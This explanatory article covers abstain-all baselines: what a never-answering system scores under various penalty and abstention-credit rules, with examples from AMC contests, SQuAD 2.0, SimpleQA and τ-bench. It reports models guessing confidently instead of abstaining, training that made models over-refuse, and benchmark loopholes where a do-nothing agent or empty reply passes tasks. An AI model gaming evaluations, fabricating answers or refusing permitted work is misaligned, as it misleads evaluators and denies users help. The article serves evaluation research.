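# Abstain-all baselines: what a system that never answers scores, and how to report it

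## What is an abstain-all baseline?

An abstain-all baseline is a system that replies "I don't know" to every question on a test. Evaluators work out what it would score and compare a real system's score with that number. The comparison matters most in testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which sometimes give a confident false answer when "I don't know" would have been better. To discourage this, test designers can score wrong answers lower than abstentions. A system that always abstains can then get a respectable score, sometimes a higher one than a system that answers many questions correctly.

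### A blank paper in a mathematics contest

School examinations have the same feature. The AMC 10 and AMC 12, contests that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs for high-school students, each have 25 multiple-choice questions with five choices apiece. A correct answer earns 6 points, a wrong answer 0, and a question left blank 1.5. A blank paper therefore scores 37.5, a quarter of the maximum of 150.

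A blank answer used to be worth more. According to AoPS Wiki, a reference site for contest mathematics, it earned 2 points before 2002 and 2.5 points from 2002 to 2006. Problems from the contests support these dates. The 2.5-point rule is "new" in a 2002 problem (AoPS Wiki, *2002 AMC 12P Problems/Problem 22*), and in a 2007 problem a student plans to leave three questions blank at 1.5 points each (LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, *2007 AMC 12B Problem 5*). From 2002 to 2006, a blank paper scored 62.5 points. On the 2002 AMC 12, a student needed 100 points to reach the next round and could get 101 with 11 correct answers and 14 blanks. Reaching 100 under the present rule takes 14 correct answers and 11 blanks.

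The table below compares a blank paper's score with average scores. The older averages are official figures from the MAA's *AMC 10/12 Statistical Results for 2000*, *AMC 10/12 Grand Statistics* for 2002 and *American Mathematics Competitions 2011 AMC 10 A Results*. The 2025 averages come from *2025 AMC 10 and AMC 12 Cutoff Scores and Qualification Thresholds* (2025), a web page where the tutoring firm Pengi AI credits them to the MAA.

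| Contest | Points per blank | Blank paper | Average score | Average minus blank paper |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| AMC 10, 2000 | 2 | 50 | 64.2 | 14.2 |
| AMC 10A, 2002 | 2.5 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 6.0 |
| AMC 12A, 2002 | 2.5 | 62.5 | 72.7 | 10.2 |
| AMC 12B, 2002 | 2.5 | 62.5 | 80.8 | 18.3 |
| AMC 10A, 2011 | 1.5 | 37.5 | 67.7 | 30.2 |
| AMC 10A, 2025 | 1.5 | 37.5 | 57.1 | 19.6 |
| AMC 12A, 2025 | 1.5 | 37.5 | 64.4 | 26.9 |

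The AMC 10A averages for 2002 and 2011 were nearly equal, at 68.5 and 67.7, but the 2002 average was only 6 points above the score for a blank sheet, while the 2011 average was 30 points above it. The raw averages alone hide this difference. The margin isn't a clean measure of ability across years either, because the papers differed in difficulty, a wrong answer scored 2.5 points less than a blank in 2002 and 1.5 less in 2011, and students presumably left more blanks when blanks earned more points. Averages also hide entrants who scored below a blank sheet. The 2002 statistics include four eleventh-graders who took the AMC 10A and averaged 49.1, about 13 points less than they would have earned by answering nothing.

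A blank paper is a trivial baseline, meaning a procedure that uses no information about the questions. Only points above its score can be credit for reading the questions and knowing something about them. Blind guessing is another trivial baseline. Khovanova (2010), in *To Guess or Not to Guess?*, calculated that a random pick among the five AMC choices earns 1.2 points on average, 0.3 fewer than a blank. Over a whole paper, guessing averages 30 points and leaving everything blank scores 37.5. If blanks earned no credit, guessing would still average 30 and the blank paper would score 0. Which trivial baseline scores higher therefore depends on the scoring rule, and the fair comparison is with the higher one. Many tests of language models ask for a free-form answer, such as a name or a date, where a blind guess is nearly always wrong. If those tests penalize wrong answers, never answering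 is usually the higher-scoring baseline.

Equal scores do not mean equal knowledge, though. A student with 5 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 5 blanks also gets exactly 37.5.

### The terms, on a ten-question answer sheet

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues of research on language models that decline to answer, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. The definition includes refusals on ethical grounds and allows for partial abstention, where a model says it can't answer but then offers a guess anyway. For scoring, it is more convenient to define an abstention narrowly, as a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". A grader has to mark every reply as correct, wrong or abstained, and how it marks partial abstentions can change the scores.

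An unanswerable item is a test question for which the benchmark (the test set together with its scoring rule) counts abstention as the right response. The question may be ambiguous, leave out information needed to answer it, or ask for something nobody could know. All other items are answerable. The benchmark's answer key determines which items are answerable, regardless of how much a given system knows, so an obscure question about a minor treaty is answerable even if no system gets it right.

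For example, a quiz might have ten questions, of which the first eight are answerable. Question 9 asks for the birthday of someone who has never made it public, and question 10 asks when "the war" ended without naming a war, so both count as unanswerable. A system gets questions 1 to 4 right and questions 5 and 6 wrong. It abstains on questions 7, 8 and 9. On question 10 it picks a war and gives a year, which the grader marks wrong.

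Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, here 7 out of 10. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, 4 out of 7, or 57%. Plain accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, 4 out of 10, or 40%. If the benchmark also gives a point for declining an unanswerable question, the system gets one for question 9 and its score rises to 50%.

The penalty, L, is the number of points deducted for a wrong answer when a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. The penalised score is the share of correct answers minus L times the share of wrong ones. A system that answers 40% of questions correctly and 30% wrongly scores 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 when L = 1, and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 when L = 2. A system that never answers scores 0 for any L. The break-even penalty is the value of L at which the two systems tie. It equals the share of correct answers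 divided by the share of wrong ones, which is 4/3 here.

A useful third system to compare is the same model made to give its best answer to every question (the answer-all policy). Suppose it gets question 7 right, gets question 8 wrong, and receives no credit on question 9.

| | The system | Same model, answering all | Abstain-all baseline |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Correct / wrong / abstained | 4 / 3 / 3 | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 10 |
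| Coverage | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Selective accuracy | 57% | 50% | undefined |
| Plain accuracy | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy with credit for declining unanswerable items | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Penalised score, L = 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalised score, L = 2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The ranking depends on the scoring rule, even though what each system knows is the same in every row. Plain accuracy ranks the answer-all policy first, a penalty of 1 ranks the selective system first, and a penalty of 2 ranks the baseline first. The baseline's selective accuracy is undefined because it would be zero correct answers divided by zero answers.

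### Two routes to a good score

The baseline does well in that table for two unrelated reasons. In the row with credit for declining, it earns 20% because two of the ten questions are unanswerable and "I don't know" is the keyed answer to both. That score doesn't reflect caution or depend on the other eight questions. It would rise if the test included more unanswerable questions, and would reach 100% if all of them were unanswerable.

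In the penalised rows, the baseline scores zero whatever the penalty. It rises in the ranking only because systems that answer can score below zero, so its rank depends on the other systems' mistakes and how heavily the rule penalises them.

The AMC belongs with the scoring rules that penalize errors, even though a blank paper receives 37.5 points. Every AMC question has a correct answer among its five choices, so a blank is never the right response. It only loses fewer points than a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewarding abstentions and penalizing errors are strategically equivalent, because one scale converts into the other. Subtracting 1.5 from the AMC's values for correct, blank and wrong answers and dividing by 4.5 gives 1, 0 and −1/3. The same kind of conversion turns the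 2002 to 2006 rule into 1, 0 and −5/7, a penalty more than twice as heavy.

A high baseline that comes from unanswerable items reflects the mix of questions, so the evaluator can report answerable and unanswerable items separately. When a system scores below the baseline because of penalties, it has lost more points on wrong answers than it gained on right ones. Some benchmarks have both unanswerable items and penalties, and evaluators need to separate the two effects before they can interpret the total score.

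### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Under plain accuracy, the abstain-all baseline scores zero, the lowest score possible, and any system with one correct answer beats it. The comparison is worthless because of a flaw in the metric, which counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer. A system that is unsure therefore loses nothing by guessing, and it can expect to gain if the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues call guessing a dominant strategy because it does at least as well as abstaining at any level of uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. Naming any date gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point. Over 3,650 such questions, the guesser could expect about ten correct answers and some 3,640 false ones, and it would rank above a model that abstained every time.

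Actual models show the same thing in a less extreme form. OpenAI reported results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini is two points more accurate overall, but its selective accuracy is about 24%, against about 46% for the newer model, and it made almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, o4-mini would score −0.51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.04. A system that abstained on every question would score 0 and beat both, which the accuracy figures don't show. The comparison is a little unfair to the two models, because nobody had told them about any penalty.

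Kalai and colleagues surveyed popular language-model benchmarks and found that the vast majority grade replies as simply right or wrong, which gives abstaining no more credit than a wrong answer. They worry that models keep a habit of guessing because developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and finished models. The argument that such grading rewards guessing is persuasive, but how much of the false output of today's models results from that incentive is a separate empirical question.

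### Selective prediction

Selective prediction pairs a predictor with a rule for when to decline to answer. Wen and colleagues write this pair as two functions. A model f takes a prompt x and produces a response y. A refusal function r takes both x and y and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the system gives the response, 1 means it abstains entirely, and values in between mean it partially abstains. In the abstain-all baseline, r equals 1 for every prompt, so the quality of f makes no difference because the system never gives its responses.

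Kalai and colleagues tested a simple refusal rule on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model responded to every SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two responses agreed. If they did, the system returned the first one. Otherwise, it abstained. The rule reduced the number of both wrong and correct answers for all four models.

Any rule for declining faces some version of that trade, which is why benchmarks for selective prediction need the baseline. A rule can always cut errors by declining more often, whether or not it declines the right questions. A rule that declines every question is the abstain-all baseline, and it makes no errors. Training can also push a model in that direction. Wen and colleagues cite two studies in which further training on examples of abstention made models wrongly refuse more questions, which a developer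 tracking only the error rate would count as progress.

On the ten-question sheet, we can check whether the system declined the right questions because the forced answers are known. It answered seven questions and got four right (57%), and it would have got one of the three it declined right. Its selection was therefore better than skipping three questions at random, though the sample is far too small to prove anything. At a penalty of 1, the system beat both the answer-all policy and the baseline. At a penalty of 2, it still beats the answer-all policy but loses to the baseline, because its three wrong answers lose six points and its four right answers earn only four.

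## How much does never answering score under different rules?

You can calculate an abstain-all baseline's score without running it, using the share of unanswerable questions in the test, u, and the points each kind of reply earns. The table covers rules that give credit for declining unanswerable questions, rules that deduct a penalty L for each wrong answer, and rules that do both.

| Reply | Credit for declining | Penalty for errors | Both |
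| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Correct answer to an answerable item | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer to an answerable item | 0 | −L | −L |
| Any answer to an unanswerable item | 0 | −L | −L |
| Abstention on an answerable item | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention on an unanswerable item | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Abstain-all score** | **u** | **0** | **u** |

Only the two abstention rows affect the baseline's score. If an abstention earns b points on an answerable item and c points on an unanswerable one, the baseline scores (1 − u)b + uc. Here b is always 0, so the baseline scores u when c is 1 and 0 when c is 0.

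The penalty in the row for answers to unanswerable items can apply even to factually correct answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested products that are supposed to answer from a given collection of documents. The documents didn't contain the answers to 18 of the 1,000 questions. Any answer to one of those 18 lost four points, even if it was correct, because the product must have got it from outside the documents. Declining earned no points, so the test's abstain-all baseline is still 0 despite the unanswerable items.

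### Credit for declining, with no penalty

Under this rule the baseline scores u. The answer-all policy earns nothing on the unanswerable items. If its accuracy on the answerable ones is a, it scores (1 − u)a, and it beats the baseline when

a > u / (1 − u).

With u = 0.3, answer-all wins only if a is above 0.3/0.7, or 42.9%. With u = 0.5, a would have to be above 1, so answer-all can't win. A model that never declined and got every answerable question right would only tie with a system that always declined, and it would lose if more than half the items were unanswerable.

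Most real systems answer some questions and decline others. Such a system's margin over the baseline is the number of answerable questions it gets right minus the number of unanswerable questions it answers, divided by the total number of questions. Wrong answers to answerable questions don't affect this margin, because the baseline also scores zero on those questions.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, half of them unanswerable. A system declines 60% of the unanswerable questions and 10% of the answerable ones, and it correctly answers 80% of the answerable questions it attempts.

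- On the 50 unanswerable items, it declines 30 and answers 20, for 30 points.
- On the 50 answerable items, it declines 5 and attempts 45, of which it gets 36 right, for 36 points.

The model scores 0.66 and the abstain-all baseline scores 0.50. The margin of 0.16 is the model's 36 correct answers minus the 20 unanswerable items it answered. If it answered everything, it would get the same 36 right and at most 5 more, for a score between 0.36 and 0.41, which is at least 25 points lower than it scores by declining some items.

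The system could not have gained those points by declining at random. A system that declines a random share of the questions scores, on average, between answer-all and abstain-all, and neither can exceed 0.50 when u = 0.5. If this system had declined 35 questions at random and kept its 80% accuracy on answerable items, it would have scored about 0.44. So on a test that is half unanswerable, a score above 0.50 shows, sampling error aside, that the system declines unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones.

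A system scores below 0.50 on such a test when it answers more unanswerable questions than it gets answerable ones right. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) uses test sets of 1,000 answerable and 1,000 unanswerable questions to evaluate a way of making small models abstain. On the hardest of the four datasets, the method raised the smallest model's score from 0.410 to 0.423, still well below the 0.50 it would have scored by never answering.

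So far u has been a fixed property of the test, but some evaluators define it separately for each model. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the dish in 2,424 photographs. They counted abstention as the right response to a photograph if the model did not rank the correct dish first and never named it in ten attempts. That makes u, and therefore the abstain-all score, about 15% for Qwen3-VL and 44% for InternVL3.5. With its ordinary settings, Qwen3-VL scored 54%. InternVL3.5 scored 17%, and the best method tested on it reached only 29%, less than the 44% it would have scored by declining every photograph. When evaluators set u this way, a weaker model gets a higher baseline, and no single baseline applies to the whole leaderboard.

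### A penalty, with nothing for declining

A system whose correct answers make up a share C of all questions, and whose wrong answers make up a share W, scores C − LW under this rule. It beats the baseline's 0 when

L < C / W,

and the right-hand side is the break-even penalty. Dividing both C and W by coverage turns it into selective accuracy / (1 − selective accuracy), the odds that an answer from the system is correct. A system with a selective accuracy of 50% breaks even at a penalty of 1. At 75% the break-even penalty is 3, at 80% it is 4 and at 90% it is 9. Coverage has dropped out. A system that answers ten questions and one that answers a thousand have the same break-even penalty if the same proportion of their answers are correct.

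The system in the worked example gave 36 correct answers and 29 wrong ones, counting the 20 answers to unanswerable items as wrong. Its break-even penalty is 36/29, about 1.24. With L = 1 it scores 0.36 − 0.29 = 0.07 and narrowly beats the baseline, but with L = 3 it scores −0.51.

Under this rule, unanswerable items make the baseline harder to beat without raising it. A system that answers every question gets a share (1 − u)a of them right and the rest wrong, so it beats the baseline only if (1 − u)a exceeds L/(1 + L). With u = 0.3 and L = 1, it needs more than 71.4% accuracy on the answerable items, compared with 50% if there were no unanswerable items.

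A penalty for wrong answers cannot reorder systems that never abstain. For these systems W = 1 − C, so the score is (1 + L)C − L, which increases with accuracy. The penalty can push them all below the abstain-all baseline without changing their order. It can change the order only when some systems abstain more than others. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared exam scoring rules on 31 language models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, and found that penalising errors left the ranking close to the one by plain accuracy. This may be partly because the models rarely abstained on the two easier benchmarks. The penalty was also mild, at 1/(n − 1) for a question with n choices. At that penalty a blind guess is worth 1/n − ((n − 1)/n) × 1/(n − 1) = 0 on average, so random guessing ties with never answering. With any heavier penalty, such as the AMC's, never answering scores higher on average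 than random guessing.

The choice of rule can decide whether a system beats the baseline. Zhang and colleagues also scored one set of replies to 512 questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs under two rules. With credit for declining the 166 unanswerable questions, the baseline would score 32.4% and Qwen3-VL scored 42.8%. With a penalty of 1 for each error and no credit for declining, the baseline would score 0 and the model scored −6.6%. (Answers could earn partial credit for agreeing with some of the human annotators, so these figures don't exactly fit the formulas above.) The model's correct answers earned more credit than it lost by answering unanswerable questions, but not enough to offset the penalties for all its errors.

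### The same rule on a scale from 0 to 1

Many evaluators prefer to avoid negative scores. They can give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a reward t for abstaining. In the conversion that Kalai and colleagues give, a penalty of L becomes a reward of

t = L / (1 + L), or in the other direction L = t / (1 − t).

Penalties L of 0, 1, 3 and 9 correspond to abstention rewards t of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Answering scores better on average than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above t. An answer with probability p of being correct scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is more than 0 when p is more than L/(1 + L), which equals t.

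Adding L to the points for every reply and dividing by 1 + L converts them from the penalty scale, so the values 1, 0 and −L become 1, t and 0. Every system's average changes in the same way, so the ranking stays the same. The baseline's score rises from 0 to t, so with L = 3 a system that never answers gets 0.75. A score of 0.70 on the new scale is below that baseline and equals −0.2 on the penalty scale, even though it might look respectable.

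Researchers use other versions of the scale as well. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, subtract t from all three values on the 0-to-1 scale, which puts the baseline back at 0. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, describe a training method by Wu and colleagues that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention. With t = 0.75, all four scales rank systems identically:

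| Scale | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Abstain-all score |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Reward scale minus t | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Errors fixed at −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

For any rule of this kind, the threshold is (a − e)/(c − e), where a, e and c are the points for abstaining, an error and a correct answer. In 258 sources, Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023, *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*) found 21 such rules that school and university examiners have used. Two of these rules differ only in scale. For a question with n choices, one from 1924 deducts 1/(n − 1) points for an error, and one from 1951 gives 1/n points for an omission. On an exam of five-choice questions, a blank paper scores 0 under the 1924 rule and 20% under the 1951 rule.

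Another rule in the review, for questions with two options, gives 0.7 for an omission and −1 for an error. A blank paper then scores 70%. The threshold for answering is 1.7/2, or 0.85, which corresponds to a penalty of about 5.7. A rule at the opposite extreme gives 0 for an omission and 1 − 1/n for a wrong answer. A blank paper then gets 0, the lowest possible score, so a candidate should answer everything.

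The above applies only to replies that a system has already given. Test-takers may reply differently depending on whether a rule penalizes wrong answers or rewards omissions. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, a study of students' decisions in real exams, says the two versions are equivalent only for students who are neutral about risk, and attributes the differences it found to risk aversion. There is less evidence for language models. Kalai and colleagues mostly told models about a reward for abstaining, and a small check with penalties suggested similar performance.

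### The margin over the baseline

The 0-to-1 scale gives a simple formula for how far a system is above or below the baseline. The system earns selective accuracy on the questions it answers and t on the ones it declines, so its score is coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage) × t. Subtracting the baseline's t leaves

margin = coverage × (selective accuracy − t).

The system in the worked example answers 65 of 100 questions and gets 36 right, a selective accuracy of 55.4%. With L = 1, t is 0.5 and the margin is 0.65 × 0.054, or 0.035. That is half its penalty-scale score of 0.07, because converting with L = 1 divides by 2.

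Whether a system beats the baseline depends only on its selective accuracy, but the size of its margin also depends on coverage. With t = 0.5, a system that answers 80% of questions at 55% accuracy has the same margin, 0.04, as one that answers 10% at 90% accuracy. Someone choosing between them would want to see both coverage and selective accuracy.

The largest possible margin shrinks as t rises. A system that answered exactly the questions it would get right would have a selective accuracy of 100%, so its margin would be its coverage times (1 − t). Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, calculated this maximum for 12 versions of small open models on 500 factual questions. The average fell from 0.237 at t = 0.5 to 0.119 at t = 0.75 and 0.047 at t = 0.9, even though the models' knowledge was the same. On the penalty scale, the ideal score would be about 0.47 at all three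 thresholds.

The 0-to-1 scale also shrinks the difference between two systems. Moon compared two methods of getting these models to abstain, and at t = 0.9 they were 0.006 apart on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.063 apart on the penalty scale. Both figures are valid and describe the same replies, but a reader who sees only the 0-to-1 scale may dismiss a difference that looks substantial on the penalty scale. Moon therefore reports both where the interpretation depends on the scale.

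Terven and colleagues point out that evaluators who test at several thresholds should calculate the margin at each one before averaging. Suppose a system answers 60% of questions at 70% accuracy when t = 0.65, and 10% at 90% accuracy when t = 0.85. Its margins are 0.03 and 0.005, so it beats the baseline at both thresholds. Pooling the two runs gives a coverage of 35%, a selective accuracy of 72.9% and an average threshold of 0.75, and the formula would then give a negative margin.

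### A penalty and credit for declining together

When a benchmark deducts L for errors and also gives a point for declining an unanswerable item, the baseline scores u on the penalty scale, whatever L is. Answer-all scores (1 − u)a − L × (1 − (1 − u)a). Setting this above u and solving for a gives

a > (u + L) / ((1 + L)(1 − u)).

With u = 0.3 and L = 1, answer-all must get more than 1.3/1.4, or 92.9%, of the answerable items right to beat abstain-all. The threshold was 42.9% with the credit alone and 71.4% with the penalty alone. It is higher with both because a system that answers an unanswerable item loses L points and also misses the one point that abstain-all gets, which leaves it 1 + L points behind on that item.

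A system that answers every item may fail to beat the abstain-all baseline even if it gets every answerable item right (a = 1). It scores (1 − u) − Lu, which exceeds the baseline's u only if u is below 1/(2 + L). That limit is one half with no penalty, one third when L = 1, one fifth when L = 3 and one eleventh when L = 9. With a penalty of 9, the system cannot beat the baseline if 10% of the items are unanswerable.

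Credit for declining unanswerable items also makes this baseline harder to beat for systems that decline selectively. With L = 1, the system in the worked example scores 0.66 − 0.29 = 0.37, below the baseline's 0.50. Without the credit, the system would score 0.07, above the baseline's 0. The credit adds 0.30 to the score of the system, which declined 30 of the 50 unanswerable items, and 0.50 to the score of the baseline, which declined all of them. It also lowers the system's break-even penalty from 1.24 to 16/29, about 0.55.

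On the 0-to-1 scale, the baseline's score of u becomes (u + L)/(1 + L), which equals t + (1 − t)u. The table gives this score for several tests. The figure in brackets is the accuracy on answerable items that answer-all must exceed to beat the baseline, and a dash means answer-all cannot beat it even with 100% accuracy. If the benchmark gives no extra credit for declining unanswerable items, the baseline keeps the top row's value for every u, but the bracketed accuracies in that row hold only for u = 0.

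| Unanswerable share u | Baseline on the penalty scale, any L | 0-to-1 scale, L = 0 (t = 0) | 0-to-1 scale, L = 1 (t = 0.5) | 0-to-1 scale, L = 3 (t = 0.75) | 0-to-1 scale, L = 9 (t = 0.9) |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) | 0.50 (50%) | 0.75 (75%) | 0.90 (90%) |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 (11.1%) | 0.55 (61.1%) | 0.775 (86.1%) | 0.91 (–) |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 (25%) | 0.60 (75%) | 0.80 (–) | 0.92 (–) |
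| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 (42.9%) | 0.65 (92.9%) | 0.825 (–) | 0.93 (–) |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 (–) | 0.75 (–) | 0.875 (–) | 0.95 (–) |

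## What does the baseline score on tests with unanswerable questions?

When a test gives a point for declining an unanswerable question and deducts nothing for errors, the abstain-all baseline scores u, the share of questions that are unanswerable. That share ranges from under 10% to 100% in published tests, so the baseline's score can be anywhere from negligible to unbeatable.

### SQuAD 2.0

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a reading test in which a system answers each question by picking out words from an accompanying paragraph. In version 1.1, every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could choose whichever words looked most related to the question without checking that they answered it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer and released the result as SQuAD 2.0.

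Crowdworkers wrote these questions. Each worker saw a whole article and wrote up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph alone could not answer. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, and also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, and a system that only looks for the name of a law will answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

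The development set, which researchers use for tuning, has 5,928 answerable and 5,945 unanswerable questions, so abstain-all scores 50.1%. The test set has 4,530 answerable and 4,332 unanswerable questions, so abstain-all scores 48.9%, as Rajpurkar and colleagues report. Their main metric is F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the reference answer. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns full credit and any answer earns none.

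| | Test F1 | Points above abstain-all |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Abstain-all baseline | 48.9 | 0 |
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 62.1 | 13.2 |
| DocumentQA | 62.3 | 13.4 |
| DocumentQA with ELMo | 66.3 | 17.4 |
| Humans | 89.5 | 40.6 |

A score of 66.3 sounds like two thirds of the way to perfect. But the best of the three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested was only 17.4 points above a system that never answered, while humans were 40.6 points above it. (Systems have long since passed the human score, so these figures are now history.)

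The best system's architecture would probably have scored even lower by answering every question than by abstaining on all of them. It had reached 85.8 F1 on version 1.1. If it had matched that score on the answerable questions in the new test and also answered all the others, it would have scored about 43.9. Perfect answers to every answerable question would have raised that to only 51.1.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also tuned the three systems in a way that protected them from scoring below the baseline. Each system estimates the probability that a question is unanswerable and abstains when the estimate is above a cutoff. The researchers picked the cutoff that gave the best F1 on the development set. A cutoff of zero means abstaining on every question, so the best cutoff can't score below 50.1 on that set. For a system tuned this way, merely beating the baseline is weak evidence of skill,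 and the size of the margin is more informative.

The baseline's score also doesn't measure how hard the unanswerable questions are to spot. Rajpurkar and colleagues built two comparison sets with automatically generated unanswerable questions, again roughly one for every answerable question. For one set they paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and for the other they swapped words by rule. Abstain-all scores about 50 on all three sets, but the best system scored 83.0 and 89.6 on the two automatic sets and 67.6 on the set with unanswerable questions written by people.

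When the researchers inspected 100 development set questions labeled unanswerable, they found that 7 had answers. If that sample is typical, about 3.5 of the baseline's 50.1 points are undeserved, because they come from declining questions that a good reader could have answered.

A reading test can also end up with unanswerable questions by accident. The crowdworkers who wrote questions for NewsQA, an earlier dataset, saw only a summary of each news article, and 9.5% of their questions had no answer in the full text. Abstain-all would have scored 9.5% on that collection, and a system that answered everything would have beaten it by getting 10.5% of the answerable questions right. The final NewsQA dataset leaves out the unanswerable questions.

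### Tests where nothing has an answer

If every item is unanswerable, u is 1 and never answering is the perfect strategy. A group at the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research (HZI) in Germany asked 57 models about 200 invented species names. HZI's *Score Calculation* gives a model 3 points for refusing, 2 for claiming limited knowledge of the species, 1 for claiming an intermediate amount and 0 for claiming extensive knowledge. A model's score is its average over the 200 names, so a system that always refuses gets the maximum of 3.

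The best models nearly matched the abstain-all baseline. The top model claimed some knowledge of only about 0.5% of the names, so its average score must have been at least 2.985. The worst model claimed some knowledge of about 92%. The test separates these two models well, but without questions about real species, it can't distinguish a model that recognizes invented names from one that refuses to discuss any species.

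In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) made multiple-choice questions unanswerable by deleting the correct option. They used 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test, and told models to abstain if no listed option was valid. The scoring rule gave 4 points for a correct choice, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. No choice could earn the 4 points, so a model's average score was the negative of the share of questions on which it chose an option. A system that always abstains therefore scores 0, the highest possible score on this test.

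All nine models scored below 0. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 9.9% of the questions, GPT-5 on 11.6% and GPT-4.1-nano on 52.2%. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. For each model, Kim and Jung also looked at only the questions it had answered correctly in every run when the right option was present. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10.2% of its set, and GPT-4.1-nano on 45.5%.

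The scoring rule gave the models some reason to guess. With 4 points for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, guessing has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 1/5. A model that assumes one of the remaining options is correct, and favours one of them, should choose it. To score well, it has to detect that none of them is correct. Changing the penalty barely changed how often models chose an option. On questions whose correct answers it could reliably give, GPT-5-mini picked an invalid option 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time with penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2. The larger penalties therefore lowered its average score from about −0.07 to −0.26 with little change in its behaviour.

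Losing to abstain-all on a test like this shows only that a model made at least one mistake. Adding the original questions makes the comparison more informative. Suppose we combine the two versions into one test, where half the items are unanswerable, and give a point for each correct choice and each correct abstention. Abstain-all would score 50%, GPT-4.1-nano 63% and GPT-5 93%, with the other seven models in between. The models' scores are a little too high, because Kim and Jung did not offer abstention as a choice on the original questions, where some models might have overused it.

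### Agents that do nothing

A language-model agent that uses tools to look up and change records can abstain by leaving them unchanged. τ-bench, from the company Sierra, tests agents on customer-service work. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and works with a database of bookings or orders. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get the money back. The agent should look up the booking, see that the policy rules out a refund, and refuse.

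In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

This happens because τ-bench compares the final database with the one a correct solution would leave. On some tasks, it also checks that the agent's messages contain certain text. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so if the task also requires no particular text, an agent that never read the customer's request passes just like one that applied the policy correctly. Zhu and colleagues found a similar loophole in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites. The language model grader accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

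The do-nothing agent also gets the same result on every attempt. Reliability can be measured with pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of k attempts. This share falls as k grows for an agent that sometimes passes a task and sometimes fails it. The do-nothing agent stays at 38% for any k, so raising k improves its position relative to less consistent agents.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 50 airline tasks, all with the same supporting software, and at least seven scored below the do-nothing agent's 38%. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4 passed 44%, but GPT-5 passed 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. The scores depend on the supporting software as well as the model, so they don't show the best each model could have done.

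GPT-5 could still have been useful as an airline agent despite such a result. It passed 15 of the 50 tasks, while the do-nothing agent would have passed 19, because it passes all the impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. The number of impossible tasks GPT-5 failed must therefore be four more than the number of possible tasks it completed. Those failures are a problem for an airline, which doesn't want its agent to issue forbidden refunds, but we can't tell from the total score how many customers GPT-5 helped. An agent that never refused would have to complete more than 61% of the possible tasks (0.38/0.62) to beat the do-nothing agent.

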